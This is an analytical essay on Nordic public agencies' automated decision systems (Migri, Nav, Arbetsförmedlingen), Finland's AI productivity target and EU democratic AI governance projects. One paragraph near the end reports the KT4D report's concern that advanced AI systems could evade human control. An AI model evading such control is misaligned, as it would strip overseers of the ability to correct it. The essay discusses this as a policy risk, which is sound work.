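Publishing the disagreements addresses a common weakness of such exercises. When a report contains only what everyone accepts, readers can't tell whether the partners agreed on a missing subject, forgot it or argued about it. Suppose a care company and a nurses' union both support training staff to use lifting robots, but disagree on whether a home that uses the robots may employ fewer nurses. A consensus report would recommend the training but might omit staffing, which matters more to both nurses and patients. A list of disputed claims can include the staffing question.

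It also suits an organisation that depends on its partners for work. Demos Helsinki can put a controversial claim in front of politicians without endorsing it or persuading every partner to sign it. The partners still have some control, since they can keep their most awkward disputes off the list. Their agreement on the seven recommendations is useful to a new government as evidence of what these organisations will support, but it doesn't show that the measures would work.

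## 2025 and 2026: automated decisions in public agencies and democratic control of AI

In November 2026 four Demos Helsinki researchers, Rasmus Kull, Johannes Mikkonen, Artturi Pura and Ella Välimäki, published *AI, automation, and public authority*, a study of Nordic agencies that have automated decisions for years. The study was the public-sector part of the FEPS-Nordic Digital Programme. At the time, Finland's Ministry of Finance was promoting AI as a way to make the whole public sector more productive, and Mikkonen used the study to argue against expecting quick savings.

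The researchers first assessed how 11 Nordic authorities make decisions, then used interviews and documents to study three more closely: Finland's immigration service, Norway's welfare administration and Sweden's employment service. Finér (2026) explains this process in *Raportti* for the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, which coordinated the project in Finland. The programme's network includes trade unions with many members in public agencies, such as Sweden's Akademikerförbundet SSR. Those unions stand to benefit from a conclusion that software can't replace officials.

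### Finland: permits without an official

The Finnish Immigration Service, Migri, has gradually expanded automated decision-making since 2016 and now uses it for eight types of residence permit. It automates only favourable decisions.

Suppose an engineer applies to renew one of these permits. The software checks her application against conditions written by people, such as a valid job and sufficient pay. If she meets them all, it grants the permit. If a document is missing or her income looks too low, it passes the case to an official, who may still approve it. The software never refuses an application, but someone with an unusual work situation, such as three part-time jobs, is more likely to have to wait for an official.

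According to Mikkonen, Migri's staff now spend more time on complicated cases, quality control and testing the system. Quality control is necessary because one badly written rule can affect thousands of permits before anyone notices. Migri also has to look for mistakenly granted permits itself, since the people who receive them have no reason to complain.

### What Finnish law allows

Finnish agencies automated decisions for years before the law clearly allowed it. In 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, who oversees whether authorities follow the law, found that the Tax Administration's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. Parliament then amended the Administrative Procedure Act, and the changes took effect in May 2023.

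An authority may now automate a decision if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. People must write the rules that the software applies, so a model that has learned its own criteria from past cases may not decide. The authority must tell recipients that the decision was automated and let them request a free review from it, unless the decision grants their request. This exception suits Migri, because people who are refused a residence permit ordinarily have no such review and appeal to a court instead. A companion law on information management requires agencies to document their automated systems and monitor their quality.

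University of Helsinki researchers, whose work appears in India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, are less satisfied. They argue that the drafters mainly wanted to keep existing automation in use, and that ordinary people are overlooked as the administration digitalises and end up as quality controllers. If an agency corrects a wrong decision only when the recipient spots it, the recipient does the agency's checking without pay or training.

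### Norway: sickness benefit

Nav, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, has automated decisions on sickness benefit since 2018. A typical claim starts when a doctor certifies that an employee can't work. The employer usually pays for the first 16 days and Nav takes over after that. The employee applies, the employer reports the pay, and Nav decides whether the employee qualifies and for how much. Software can do this when the records are complete and consistent. The rules are harder to apply to somebody who has two employers and has gone back to one of them part-time.

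Before automation, a Nav employee could handle more than 100 cases a day. The number has since fallen to under ten, because the software handles the easy cases and the remaining ones take longer.

The job has also become more fragmented. Caseworkers at Nav used to follow a case from arrival to decision. According to Alsos and Strand's *Digitalisering av saksbehandlerrollen i Nav*, since partial automation they resolve individual points that the software can't handle, and cases come from a national queue. The two researchers ask whether these changes threaten claimants' legal protection. An official who settles a single question about income may never see the medical problem or earlier mistake that explains it.

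### Sweden: advice that officials must argue against

Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish employment service, introduced a machine-learning system in 2020 to help decide which jobseekers should get more personal support. It estimates a new jobseeker's prospects from the records of earlier jobseekers and recommends a level of service. An official formally makes the decision.

Officials have to give separate reasons for a decision only when they depart from the software's recommendation. For example, a man whose record looks promising may tell an official that he has stopped opening his post. The official may be convinced that he needs more help, but would have to find time to write up the case for it, so agreeing with the software is easier when the waiting room is full.

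Mikkonen objects that the system can narrow officials' discretion while leaving them responsible for the outcome, which he sees as a threat to their own legal protection. Requiring written reasons has a reasonable purpose, since it makes it harder for officials to favour people they like. But if the agency asks for reasons only when officials disagree with the system, it learns little about the cases where they should have disagreed and didn't. Arbetsförmedlingen could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official followed the advice.

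Of the three systems, Finér describes only the Swedish one as based on machine learning, and officials use it for advice. Mikkonen considers this typical because agencies can use learning systems only to a limited extent, mostly as assistants, and complicated life situations are hard to automate widely. The law restricts the use of AI in all the Nordic countries.

Kull and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties are rarely technological, and put more weight on organisational skills, legal interpretation, procurement and accountability. They make thirteen recommendations to public organisations and European policymakers. According to Demokraatti's *Tekoäly ei ole oikotie säästöihin* (2026), the main demands are that agencies have real means to supervise their systems and correct errors, and that citizens can understand a decision well enough to challenge it. Besides lawyers, agencies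 also need people who can buy and direct complex systems. Mikkonen warns that without them the administration will become dependent on its suppliers.

### Does automation save money?

Mikkonen's most disputed claim is that AI is not a quick way to save money. The figures from Nav don't show whether Nav saved any, so they support the claim less strongly than they appear to.

Automation could save an agency a great deal of labour even as each official handles far fewer cases. In an invented example, 980 of 1,000 claims are easy and take 3.5 minutes each, while 20 are hard and take 50 minutes each. Handling them all by hand takes 4,430 minutes, so an official with a working day of 450 minutes gets through about 102 mixed claims. Once software handles the easy claims, the official can finish only nine a day, because all of them are hard. The 1,000 claims now take 1,000 minutes of staff time,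 77 per cent less than before.

The claim therefore depends on the costs that automation adds. In the example, the agency loses its saving if testing, quality control and maintenance take more than 3,430 minutes per 1,000 claims. The number of claims matters a lot because testing a new rule takes about as long for a small benefit as for a large one. With 10,000 claims a year, the agency saves about 570 hours of handling, roughly a third of one employee's working year, and hiring one tester would cancel that saving. With a million claims, it saves about 57,000 hours, enough to staff a department of testers, though it still has to pay for the software.

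Kull and colleagues base their findings on interviews, documents and a comparison of the three cases. This is good evidence that automation created new work, which officials are well placed to describe. It is much weaker evidence of how the costs compare with the savings. Measuring that would require each agency's full spending before and after automation, adjusted for the number and difficulty of the cases it handled. The three cases better support Mikkonen's more careful statement that new technology often fails to raise productivity quickly, since Migri has been expanding automation for ten years and has reached eight permit types.

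Finland's faster processing of work permits supports the case for automation, because applicants and employers benefit from a shorter wait even if the agency spends as much as before. But shorter waits have other causes too. Since 2022 a fast track has promised specialists and start-up founders a decision within two weeks, and an agency can speed up any queue by prioritising it or adding staff. Processing times alone can't show how much of the improvement came from software, or whether each permit became cheaper.

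### The ministry's 20 per cent

The finance ministry's expectations are much higher. In June 2026 its permanent secretary, Juha Majanen, set out a plan for the public sector, including health and social services, to run on AI by 2031. The ministry expected productivity to rise by at least 20 per cent. About 700,000 employees would be directly affected, according to *芬蘭公部門2031年前全面導入AI 70萬員工受衝擊* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency.

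A 20 per cent rise in productivity means providing the same services with about a sixth less input. If labour were the only input, that would equal the work of some 117,000 people. Automation of the kind used at Nav could achieve only part of this saving. To achieve all of it, even with the 77 per cent saving in the invented example and no added costs, such casework would have to make up more than a fifth of public employees' work, and many of those employees are nurses and teachers.

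Teemu Roos, a computer science professor at the University of Helsinki, questioned the ministry's figure. He said studies typically find gains of only a few per cent from introducing AI, and he saw no reason why the public sector should differ much from the private companies in most of those studies. Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026) also reports that Jarkko Levasma, who leads the ministry's AI project, admitted that the figure came from a best-case scenario and had no actual calculation behind it. The ministry planned to publish three scenarios in the autumn. Anna-Kaisa Ikonen, the minister for local and regional government, still considered the target realistic.

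Levasma's admission is more damaging than Roos's comparison. A best case is a poor basis for claiming "at least 20 per cent", even though past studies may underestimate newer, more capable systems. A ministry that budgets for that saving could cut staff before it arrives, while agencies still need experienced officials to test the software and handle hard cases.

Roos also doubted the plan for a shared platform that would run the best available model in a Finnish cloud service. American companies sell many of the strongest models and treat them as trade secrets, so he thought it would be hard to persuade the companies to hand them over. For some tasks, he suggested smaller, openly available models that an agency can run on its own computers. Majanen replied that the platform could use European, Nordic or even Finnish models. The ministry's plan faces the problem of supplier dependence that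 Mikkonen raised.

### Newer systems

Three systems introduced between 2016 and 2020 provide little evidence about the AI agents of 2026, which can plan and carry out tasks with many steps, read free text and use other software. An agent might take over some of the testing and document checking that officials now do, which would change how much work automation saves overall. The older systems provide better evidence about responsibility, because Finnish law still requires people to write the rules for an automated decision. An agent may therefore prepare a case but can't decide it by its own judgement.

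The Finnish innovation fund Sitra held an event, *Towards Agentic State* (2026), on where in the public sector to apply such agents. In September 2026 *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that the small municipality of Humppila had given AI tasks previously done by its administrative director and technical director. Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, opened an inquiry on her own initiative into which tasks the municipality gives to AI and who is responsible for the results, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026). She did not suspect misconduct.

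Even if a person still signs every decision in Humppila, the remaining officials may lack the expertise to judge a proposal drafted by AI. They would then face the same pressure to agree with it as the staff of the Swedish employment service.

### Six pillars of democracy

The studies described so far start with a system that an employer or agency already uses. By then, designers have chosen its purpose and data, often in another country. Ojanen, Björk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* that democratic control has to begin earlier. Their policy brief makes recommendations to the EU for 2026–2028. It comes from Knowledge Technologies for Democracy (KT4D), a three-year research project, funded by Horizon Europe, that ended in January 2026.

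Ojanen and colleagues divide democracy into six "pillars": participation, freedom, equality, rule of law, knowledge and transparency. They split the life of an AI system into four stages (design, data, development and deployment) and ask which public rules could protect each pillar at each stage. They think some stages matter more for particular pillars, such as development for equality and transparency, and deployment for the rule of law.

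Equality shows how this works. Imagine an employment agency that wants software to recommend which jobseekers get extra help.

At the design stage, the agency defines the system's purpose. A system meant to find the people most likely to get a job could make the opposite recommendations to one meant to find the people who most need support. The agency can require the supplier to involve disabled jobseekers and minorities, and to make the service accessible to them.

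The past records used as data may include few disabled people, or may label someone as unmotivated when a previous official never offered them a suitable course. The agency can demand a datasheet that documents where the records came from and how people labelled them. The EU AI Act also sets quality requirements for the data used in high-risk systems.

During development, engineers can give records from a small group more weight, so that the model can't perform well on average while performing badly for that group. They can also adjust the finished model's recommendations. Ojanen and colleagues point out that such measures may make a model less accurate, and want regulators to give guidance on the trade-off. If the agency adjusts recommendations by setting a different threshold for each ethnic group, that may itself be direct discrimination.

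Once the system is in use, the agency may find that its jobseekers no longer resemble those in the data, perhaps because a factory has closed. It has to monitor who receives help, correct errors and give people a way to challenge decisions. It may return to the design stage because of what it learns.

This largely overlaps with Demos Helsinki's 2022 framework against discrimination, which also followed a system from design to use. It mainly adds the underlying infrastructure, such as the chips, data centres, cloud services and large models that few agencies could build. Ojanen and colleagues fear that a handful of companies will control all of these, leaving public bodies to negotiate only the remaining details.

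### From principles to an EU programme

The brief contains 18 recommendations in five areas: enforcement, public AI infrastructure, investment, AI literacy, and research and standards. Ojanen and colleagues want more resources for the authorities that enforce EU digital law, and joint guidance where laws overlap. They call for shared European chips, data, computing power, cloud services and models, with provisions for public use. They also recommend that public buyers set conditions on transparency and, where appropriate, buy European, and that cities keep registers citizens can use to oversee and audit the cities' AI systems.

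These steps would prepare for wider democratic use of AI in 2029–2032 and for "AI sovereignty" by 2035, meaning that citizens and public institutions can govern critical AI systems and no longer depend on outside companies. The paper warns against replacing foreign technology giants with domestic ones, which would change the owner without giving the public more control.

The researchers developed this programme with AI policy experts, partly through a survey, and reviewers from the project's partner organisations checked the full report. This process can improve a proposal, but nobody has yet tested the framework on a working system to measure whether decisions become fairer or citizens gain influence. The brief also doesn't estimate the cost of the public infrastructure it proposes. Roos's remarks suggest the cost could be high, since he thinks European companies are currently weak competitors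 and American ones are selling their models at a loss to stay ahead.

The six pillars can also conflict. Publishing a powerful model lets outsiders inspect it and reduces dependence on its developer, but also lets anyone misuse it to produce disinformation. Restricting access reduces that risk but concentrates power. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off without giving a rule for settling it. Perhaps a democratic framework should leave it to elected politicians, though they would still need to know how large each risk is.

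The full report briefly discusses the danger that advanced AI systems could evade human control, a subject that rarely appears in Demos Helsinki's work on AI. Ojanen and colleagues list this danger as a threat to freedom. One possible safeguard they describe is a licence for large training runs, which would require developers to get government approval before using computing power on that scale. The brief's 18 recommendations for 2026–2028 do not include such licences.

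The full report criticises the European Commission's 2025 package to simplify AI law because it weakens safeguards on high-risk systems. The brief nevertheless advises using the package to centralise supervision of general-purpose AI in the Commission's AI Office.

### FORSEE and the meaning of success

Demos Helsinki's next large research project on AI, FORSEE (Forging Successful AI Applications for European Economy and Society), studies what counts as a successful AI system. It began in February 2025 with Horizon Europe funding, according to AlphaGalileo's *Major EU project to investigate societal benefits and risks of AI*. It runs until January 2028. University College Dublin coordinates the eight partners, which include Tilburg University, Trinity College Dublin, the social science centre WZB in Berlin and an association of small digital companies. Demos Helsinki is responsible for turning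 the research into tools for policymakers and will also develop scenarios for democratic AI.

The researchers use two sociological theories. According to the social construction of technology, different groups see different purposes in the same invention, and their conflicts and compromises shape what it becomes. The sociology of expectations is about how promises about a technology attract money and support before anyone knows whether it will work. The finance ministry's 20 per cent figure would be a good case for the second theory.

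FORSEE's partners compare how public institutions, companies, civil society groups and the wider public define success, and identify where those definitions clash. They pay particular attention to gender, labour and the environment. By the end of the project, they want to produce a method for evaluating AI applications and a prototype register of their risks and harms.

So far the project has more plans than results. CORDIS's *Redefining the Concept of AI Success*, a summary on the EU's research portal, describes early work on the views of institutions and planned reports on criteria for success. It also presents human-centred, sustainable AI as Europe's strategic advantage, which is closer to an assumption than a finding. Demos Helsinki calls the importance of social context a hypothesis, but tells policymakers that inclusive processes will improve outcomes. To test this, the researchers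 would need to include cases where a system worked well without much consultation, or failed despite plenty of it.

Nav's sickness benefit system shows why the definition of success matters. A finance official might judge the system by its cost per decision, and most claimants by how soon they are paid. For the man who has two employers and has only partly recovered, it succeeds if a caseworker now has 50 minutes for him.
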